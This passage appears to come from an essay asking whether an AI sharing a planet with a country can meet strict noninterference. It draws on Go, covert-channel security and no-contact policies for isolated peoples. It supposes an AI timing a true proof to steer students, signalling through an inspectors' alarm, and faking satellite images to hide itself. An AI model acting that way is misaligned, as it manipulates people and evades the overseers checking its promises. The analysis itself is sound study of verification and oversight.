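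All of these people received advice, but the AI on the plateau gives none. People who know of it could still try to guess what it would think. An official who must decide whether a dam is safe might ask what the AI would conclude, but the official has to work that out from the same evidence and with the same blind spots, so the guess adds no information, though it may make the official more confident. The AI's silence doesn't help either, because an AI that has promised not to interfere would stay silent even if the dam were about to burst. Rival politicians could each insist that the AI would agree with them, and nobody could prove them wrong.

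No published experiment seems to have tested whether people defer to a silent AI in this way. The closest evidence comes from Go. Shin and colleagues describe how, in the 19 months before Leela Zero, professionals met to work out the reasoning behind AlphaGo's strange moves. They cared what a superior mind was thinking and had records of its games, yet their decisions hardly improved. The job applicants who described themselves as more analytical because they thought an AI would prefer it were also acting on a guess, but they stood to gain if they guessed right.

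Having an AI to consult may also weaken people's habit of consulting one another. A commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes players at school who reviewed their games with a program that was stronger than any classmate but couldn't replace the conversation. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns an AI that people could use. If an AI were silent, people could still consult only one another.

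### Persuasion, imitation and what seems worth doing

An AI could change people's values by persuading them, which requires it to send a message. The AI on the plateau sends none, although a relay might carry its arguments.

People can also imitate an AI without hearing any argument, as long as they can see what it does. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of Go games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. Human players had long been moving closer to the program's choices, but agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such programs became available. Professionals' opening moves also became less varied. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can abandon the old openings and then settle on the same new ones. Podcast hosts who picked up "delve" were also imitating an AI. In both cases people had access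 to the AI's output, and they could not copy an AI that showed nobody its work.

A presence effect is most plausible when people change their minds about which activities are worth doing, because such a change needs neither a message nor an example. The Go player Lee Sedol said in 2024 that people used to feel awe at originality and creativity, and that much of that awe had vanished since AI appeared. He also said he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted on the TalkChess forum (2026), he said that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an answer key isn't art. But his account has varied with the occasion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that he spoke of "an era of collaboration" in March 2026 while demonstrating a program for an AI start-up.

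Chess suggests that many people don't need to be better than a machine at something to enjoy it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play. Most of them were never going to be champion, and they can still try to beat a friend. Research may be more vulnerable because part of its appeal is finding something that nobody knew. A doctoral student quoted in Mint's *Zero-sum game?* described a "spiritual crisis" at the thought that AI would take over the most meaningful part of the work and leave mathematicians as spectators. An unpublished proof on the plateau could spoil the pleasure of discovery for a mathematician who cares mainly about being first, but not for one who cares about understanding, which the Fields medallists argue is what matters.

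People can also reconsider their values deliberately. At the July congress, Tao urged mathematicians to start asking philosophical questions about the goals and values of their field, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). If AI led mathematicians to value explaining results over being first to prove them, many might prefer the change.

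### Responding to a true fact

It seems odd to call any of this interference. A student who learns that an AI can prove theorems, and decides to study medicine instead of mathematics, has responded sensibly to a fact. Nobody lied to her or threatened her. Protecting her original choice would mean hiding the AI's abilities from her, which would respect her autonomy much less. People also give up running or the violin after meeting somebody far better, and nobody thinks that person has wronged them.

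The usual reply is that somebody created that fact and is responsible for it. If a company dams a river and a farmer downstream switches to a crop that needs less water, her decision is rational and entirely her own, but the company is still responsible for the dry field. In the same way, the student can be fully autonomous while the people who built the AI are responsible for the choice she faced. The Fields medallists similarly say that whether AI helps or damages mathematics depends largely on the people who control it.

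The reply is even stronger if the AI chooses which facts people learn. Suppose it wants fewer human mathematicians and publishes a spectacular, correct proof the week before students choose their courses. The students would be responding to the truth, but the AI would still have steered them. If it publishes nothing and people know only that it exists, it has made no such choice, and whoever created it is responsible. The objection therefore works best against the claim that the AI's mere existence is a wrong. It doesn't show that the AI's existence has no influence, or that every true announcement is harmless.

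### Isolating a presence effect

A study that isolated a presence effect would vary knowledge and access separately:

| | People don't know about the AI | People know about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No access** | A | B |
| **Access** | C | D |

The difference between B and A is the effect of knowledge alone, and the difference between D and B is the effect of access among people who already know. People in C would get the AI's help without being told where it came from. The Go research compares B with D. Group A is hard to find because nearly everybody has heard of a famous AI by the time anyone studies it.

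Researchers could create group A with an obscure kind of puzzle that a program already solves better than any person. They would tell half the volunteers about the program, truthfully, and tell the other half nothing. Everyone would work without AI, and nobody would compete against the program or be judged by it. The researchers could then compare how long people persisted, whether they came back the next week and how worthwhile they found the puzzles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about

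2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people in each group. A third group could hear about a human champion who was equally far ahead, to see whether it matters that the superior mind is an AI. A fourth could see some of the program's solutions, which would separate the effect of its existence from the effect of what it publishes.

An hour-long puzzle experiment is a poor model of living alongside a superintelligence for a lifetime, so researchers would also need to study cases in which people heard about an AI well before they could use it. They could count how many Korean children started Go lessons between March 2016 and October 2017, and compare the trend with enrolment in violin or swimming classes. Unlike the studies of professionals, this would include people who never took up the game. If everyone heard about a superintelligence on the same day, there would be no uninformed group for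 comparison, and researchers would have to rely on what people had said beforehand they wanted to do with their lives.

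## Whether coexistence can satisfy strict noninterference

An AI that was never built would meet strict noninterference, and so would one in a galaxy whose light can never reach Earth, but few people would call either case coexistence. Whether a closer AI can meet the standard depends on how much it and the country interact, and on which test people apply. The signal test is the purge test, and the presence test compares the actual world with one without the AI.

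### Degrees of coexistence

The table covers only what each kind of coexistence requires by itself. Physical leaks such as heat could make any of them fail.

| What the AI and the country share | Signal test | Presence test |
|---|---|---|
| A universe | Can pass | Can pass |
| People's knowledge that the AI exists | Can pass | Must fail |
| A limited resource | Can pass, with fixed shares | Must fail if people would have used the AI's share |
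| Trade | Must fail | Must fail |
| Answers to people's questions | Must fail | Must fail |
| Protection from outside harm | Must fail | Must fail |

People who know about the AI believe something they wouldn't believe if it didn't exist, so their knowledge is enough to fail the presence test. If they would have believed in it anyway, say because of an old rumour, its existence makes no difference to them, but then they don't know that it exists.

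Trade, answers and protection fail both tests because nobody would want them if they made no difference. Suppose the AI deflects an asteroid before any telescope has spotted it. People notice nothing, but the asteroid would hit if the deflection were deleted from the history, so the deflection is an enormous interference under the signal test.

The AI on the plateau has made people a promise, so they know it exists. Any arrangement that begins with a promise therefore fails the presence test, even if the AI keeps its promise.

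### The argument that coexistence must fail

The full argument has six premises:

1. In any coexistence worth the name, people know that the AI exists and has promised to leave them alone.
2. People who know this think or act at least slightly differently than they would if there were no AI.
3. What an AI does on the same planet eventually makes a physical difference to something people observe.
4. People can't rely on a promise that they have no way of checking.
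5. Checking requires evidence that would be different if the AI had broken the promise.
6. Evidence that depends on the AI's conduct is a channel from the AI to people.

Coexistence fails the presence test because people know the AI exists, and it fails the signal test because the AI has physical effects. The premises about checking matter because they would apply even if engineers could block every physical effect.

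Premise 1 depends partly on how "coexistence" is defined. If the term includes a hidden AI that shares the planet with people who have never heard of it, the argument needs a different starting point.

The second premise is hard to deny in its weakest form, because the belief itself is a difference. How much else changes is an empirical question. In the 19 months when Go professionals knew about AlphaGo but had no comparable program to study, the quality of their play hardly changed.

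The third depends on chaos in the atmosphere, which turns small releases of heat into different storms within weeks. It seems to hold for any AI that works outdoors on the same planet, but it doesn't hold for an AI so far away that light from it hasn't arrived.

Premise 4 is easier to attack, because people rely on many promises they can't check. Engineers might also check the AI's design instead of its conduct. They could prove before switching it on that it can't interfere, as Murray's team did for storage channels in seL4, and never look at it again. But people would still need to know that the machine on the plateau matched the design in the proof. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, the covert-channel researcher Jonathan Millen pointed out that a security chip can confirm that a computer started with genuine software, but not that the software is correct or free of covert channels.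 People would need both the proof and continuing confirmation that nobody, including the AI, had changed the machine.

Premise 5 follows from what evidence is. An observation that would look the same whether or not the AI had kept its promise can't change anyone's mind, just as decades of quiet can't show whether the AI is watching in secret. The last premise applies the general rule behind noninterference. Young explains in *Non-Interference* that if the low user ever sees results that vary with the high user's actions, the high user can send a bit.

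### When an "all clear" carries information

Suppose inspectors on the plateau broadcast either "all clear" or "alarm" to the country every evening. Moskowitz and Kang give the standard formula, in which an event of probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information. If the inspectors always play a recording of "all clear", whatever the AI does, P is 1, so the message carries zero bits and is useless as a check.

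Now suppose people think there is a 1% chance each day that the AI breaks its promise, and the inspectors catch 90% of breaches and never raise a false alarm. The chance of an "all clear" is 99.1%, so hearing one provides

−log₂ 0.991 ≈ 0.013 bits

and lowers the chance that the AI broke its promise that day from 1% to about 0.1%. People can't have this reassurance without the information.

Anyone already certain that the AI would behave learns nothing from the same broadcast. The broadcast is still a channel, because the AI could choose to set off the alarm.

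The channel can be very narrow. The alarm must depend on whether the AI broke its promise, but it needn't depend on which permitted things the AI did, so every permitted course of action can produce the same "all clear". As long as the AI keeps its promise, deleting its actions doesn't change what people hear. The broadcast fails the strict definition only because that definition also covers histories in which the AI breaks its promise.

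If the first alarm ends the arrangement, the AI can signal only by choosing which day to raise it. Over a century that gives it about 15 bits, as with the lamp it can turn off only once. Yearly broadcasts would reduce this to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, but a breach could then go unreported for up to a year.

Millen told Muehlhauser that noninterference models treat leaking even a fraction of a bit as too much, but that people really want to know whether someone can set up a recurrent channel that carries a lot of information. An alarm that can sound only once isn't a recurrent channel. The checking premise is therefore true, but it establishes a much smaller leak than "no verification without influence" suggests.

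Keeping the leak that small would be difficult in practice. Inspectors would see furnaces, traffic and building work, and might reveal some of what they saw by sounding worried. Proctor and Neumann argue that every release of information from high to low is inherently a covert channel, because other data often comes out with the intended data, and a malicious program can hide more in the intended data. A sealed device with a green light and a red light would be safer than a spokesman, if people could be sure how it worked.

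### Refusing to help

The AI could also influence people by letting them know it won't help them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood that would do $20 billion of damage, and a $1 billion sea wall would prevent the damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, so without the AI people would build the wall. If they think there is a 60% chance that the AI would rescue them, the expected loss falls to $0.8 billion and they don't build it. If the AI then convinced them that it wouldn't help, they would build it after all.

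If everyone believes the AI will refuse to rescue a city from flooding, the city will build its wall after all. In this case, the refusal changes people's plans to roughly what they would have been without the AI, though people might still spend years petitioning it or resent it for letting a city drown. If the AI kept its policy secret, people would have to guess, and they might build too little or too much. No policy on rescue, including silence, is sure to leave everyone's plans unchanged.

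Governments face a similar problem with isolated peoples. According to Survival International's *Defending tribes' right to remain uncontacted* (2015), the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that a government fails in its duty to protect such peoples if it refuses well-planned contact.

### No-contact policies

At least 196 Indigenous groups live with little or no contact with the outside world, according to an estimate in Live Science's *Who are the least-contacted people on Earth?*, though "uncontacted" has no strict definition. According to Agência Brasil's *The challenge of protecting the Amazon’s uncontacted peoples* (2023), Brazil's government stopped seeking out such groups in the 1980s because so many people died after contact, but it still allows contact when a group is in danger.

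Peru passed a law in 2006 that recognises a right to live in isolation and obliges the state to protect it. *Aislados* (Jabiel, 2026) reports that about 7,500 people there live in isolation or are in the early stages of contact, and that the country's reserves for them cover more than 4.5 million hectares. India stopped sending expeditions to North Sentinel Island, in the Andaman Islands, after 1996, according to an interview with a government anthropologist in The Hindu. The government estimates that about 50 people live on the island, and outsiders must stay five kilometres away.

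A great deal of outside influence still reaches the Mashco Piro of Peru. They sometimes visit neighbouring communities and take food, and Jabiel reports that logging, illegal mining and drug trafficking are driving them out of the forest more often. In August 2025 a logging company built an illegal bridge in their territory to bring in bulldozers. Heath (2026) reports in *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* that the government has since refused to reserve the land, although such incursions are often fatal because isolated people have little immunity to common diseases.

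In Brazil's Javari Valley, seven solar-powered devices that recite the Bible turned up and people saw drones of unknown origin, according to the Indigenous-rights organisation CTI (2025). The government's own Indigenous agency, FUNAI, leaves axes and machetes for the Massaco people so that they won't go to farms or logging camps for them. PetaPixel's *Photos Taken on Remote Cameras Reveal Uncontacted Tribe in Amazon Rainforest* (2024) notes that such gifts were once used to lure people into contact. The Massaco population has at least doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250, according to Euronews (2024). The policy seems to be working, but it fails the signal test each time FUNAI leaves tools.

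### Watching without making contact

Keeping outsiders away requires somebody to watch. India uses sea patrols, and Brazil uses guard posts and flights, but flights can frighten the people below. Kesler and Walker (2015), in *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia*, mention photographs of villagers running for cover from low-flying survey planes or shooting arrows at them, and recommend satellites instead.

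In *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (2023), Walker, Flinn and colleagues used satellites to follow a group of 500 to 1,000 people in the Brazilian state of Acre. The area the group cleared for villages and gardens had grown by about 17% a year since 2015. The researchers treat this as tentative support for no-contact policies, but better access to steel tools may explain part of the growth. The nearest contacted Indigenous village is only 13 kilometres away, and neighbours leave machetes and even plant gardens, hoping to prevent raids.

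Protection can also depend on proving that a group exists. Brazil has registered 115 isolated groups but confirmed only 29. In *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*, Gonçalves (2025) quotes a former FUNAI official who says the agency must gather extensive evidence to protect land, while a statement that nobody lives there is enough to open it to development.

Outsiders do all of this checking. The people of North Sentinel can't inspect India's patrol records, and India doesn't have to send them an "all clear". That avoids the verification channel, but only because the protected people can't hold anyone to the policy.

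### Whether isolation is a choice

Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, tracked eight isolated groups by satellite and found only one that was large and growing. They recommended contact with groups that weren't growing, provided that governments could supply long-term medical care. They also reported that people interviewed after contact all said they had stayed isolated mainly because they feared extermination and slavery, and that they had wanted to trade for steel tools.

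Those interviews are important evidence, but they leave out everyone who still avoids contact. Feather (2015) argued in *Isolated tribes*, an earlier reply to Walker and Hill, that the people themselves should decide if, when and how contact happens. The Brazilian government experts in Survival International's *Brazilian experts blast US academics' call* say that contact is never fully under control, even when teams have all the resources they need.

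Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* attributes to Walker and Hill the view that isolated people would welcome contact if they had full information. Nobody can test this without giving them the information, which requires contact. The anthropologist Anstice Justin, who visited North Sentinel on official missions, accepts such contact. He told AFP, in Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026), that carefully regulated meetings could at least warn the islanders about intruders.

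Both sides see isolation as largely a response to outsiders, though their recommendations differ. The Mashco Piro withdrew deep into the forest to escape violence and disease during the rubber boom of the late nineteenth century. They were reacting at first to what outsiders did, but people who still hide from outsiders they have never met are also reacting to the outsiders' existence. A decision made out of fear can still be their own, and forcing contact on them wouldn't undo the fear. But because the existence of outsiders already affects how they live, leaving them alone can't restore the lives they would have had without outsiders.

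The comparison with an AI is loose. Nobody negotiated a promise with the Sentinelese, whereas the country's ten million people can read a treaty and argue about it. Loggers, missionaries and thrill-seekers cause many of the breaches in the Amazon and the Andamans, against state policy. The AI might control everything on the plateau, which would make its promise easier to keep. Disease, one of the greatest dangers of contact, has no obvious equivalent. Isolated peoples also have allies among the outsiders, including Indigenous organisations that can protest and lobby, while the country might have nobody on the plateau to speak for it.

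### Ways out

Complete physical separation could meet the standard without loosening it. Proctor and Neumann describe a system with a separate computer for each security level and no electronic connection between them. Such a system can't contain covert channels, but people have to carry data between the machines by hand, which makes it impractical for many purposes. For an AI and a country to be separated this completely, they would have to be so far apart that nothing could ever pass between them, and they would coexist only in the sense of being in the same universe. Moving the AI to Neptune's orbit would reduce its influence but wouldn't meet the standard.

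Concealing the AI would remove the effects of people knowing about it. Nobody would stay home from a demonstration or give up mathematics because of an AI they had never heard of. Concealment also fits the literal meaning of noninterference, which Millen described to Muehlhauser as a guarantee that an unauthorised observer can't tell when a more privileged user is present. But the AI's heat would still affect the weather, and to keep the plateau secret the AI might have to alter satellite images or mislead anyone who came near, which would interfere with people more than being seen would.

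The moral objection to concealment is at least as serious. People can't accept, reject or enforce a promise that nobody has made to them. Whoever kept the secret would be deciding that they were better off not knowing one of the most important facts about their world. Concealment might bring the country closer to how it would be without the AI, but it would mean abandoning the agreement that the standard was supposed to describe.

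The AI could promise to have no effect on a narrower list of variables, such as vote counts, court rulings and drinking water, and leave out copper prices and river temperatures. That promise can be strict for something as contained as a vote-counting machine with no outside connections, but not for the result of an election, because a storm that the AI set off by accident could keep some voters at home. A promise about elections would have to make an exception for effects that the AI couldn't predict.

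Permitted gateways also allow a strict rule, but a different one. The AI would promise to have no influence except through the review board, but the promise would not cover how much influence the board lets through. Approximate guarantees, such as a cap in bits, are not strict, and admitting this is more honest than calling them strict and ignoring small effects.

### An empty standard or a useful ideal

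The case for calling the standard empty is strong. If every arrangement fails, the standard can't separate an AI that warms a river by one degree from one that floods a valley. People can't fairly blame the AI for breaking a rule it couldn't keep. A government that enforced the rule anyway would have to choose which breaches to punish, and could always find one when it wanted an excuse. The standard also counts a rescue as interference and rewards concealment, so moving closer to it can make people worse off. Specialists have also questioned the standard, and in *Non-Interference*, Ryan, McLean and colleagues (2001) devoted a conference panel to who needs it.

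Still, a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it. The team that tried to prove noninterference for seL4 found channels its own experts hadn't suspected, and a looser goal might have let them stop earlier. No-contact policies never achieve zero contact either, but the goal still gives people a reason to object to the bridge and the Bible devices. Proctor and Neumann complained that developers treated security policy as "an ideal to approach, not as a requirement to meet". They meant this as a criticism because they thought practical computers could meet the requirement, but a planet has some channels that can't be closed, so an ideal to approach may be the most anyone can ask for there.

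The standard alone is enough to rank some arrangements. A treaty that allows every leak another does, and more, is further from noninterference. But most real choices involve trade-offs. Fixed shares of the radio spectrum, for example, do better on the signal test, while dynamic sharing does better on the presence test, so people have to decide which effect matters more to them.

Strict noninterference therefore works better as a method of inspection than as a treaty clause. Negotiators could start from the rule that the AI isn't allowed to affect anything, then list each effect they can't or don't want to remove, with a reason and a limit. For the Massaco, Brazil might list the axes and machetes it occasionally leaves, because without them people would go to the logging camps.
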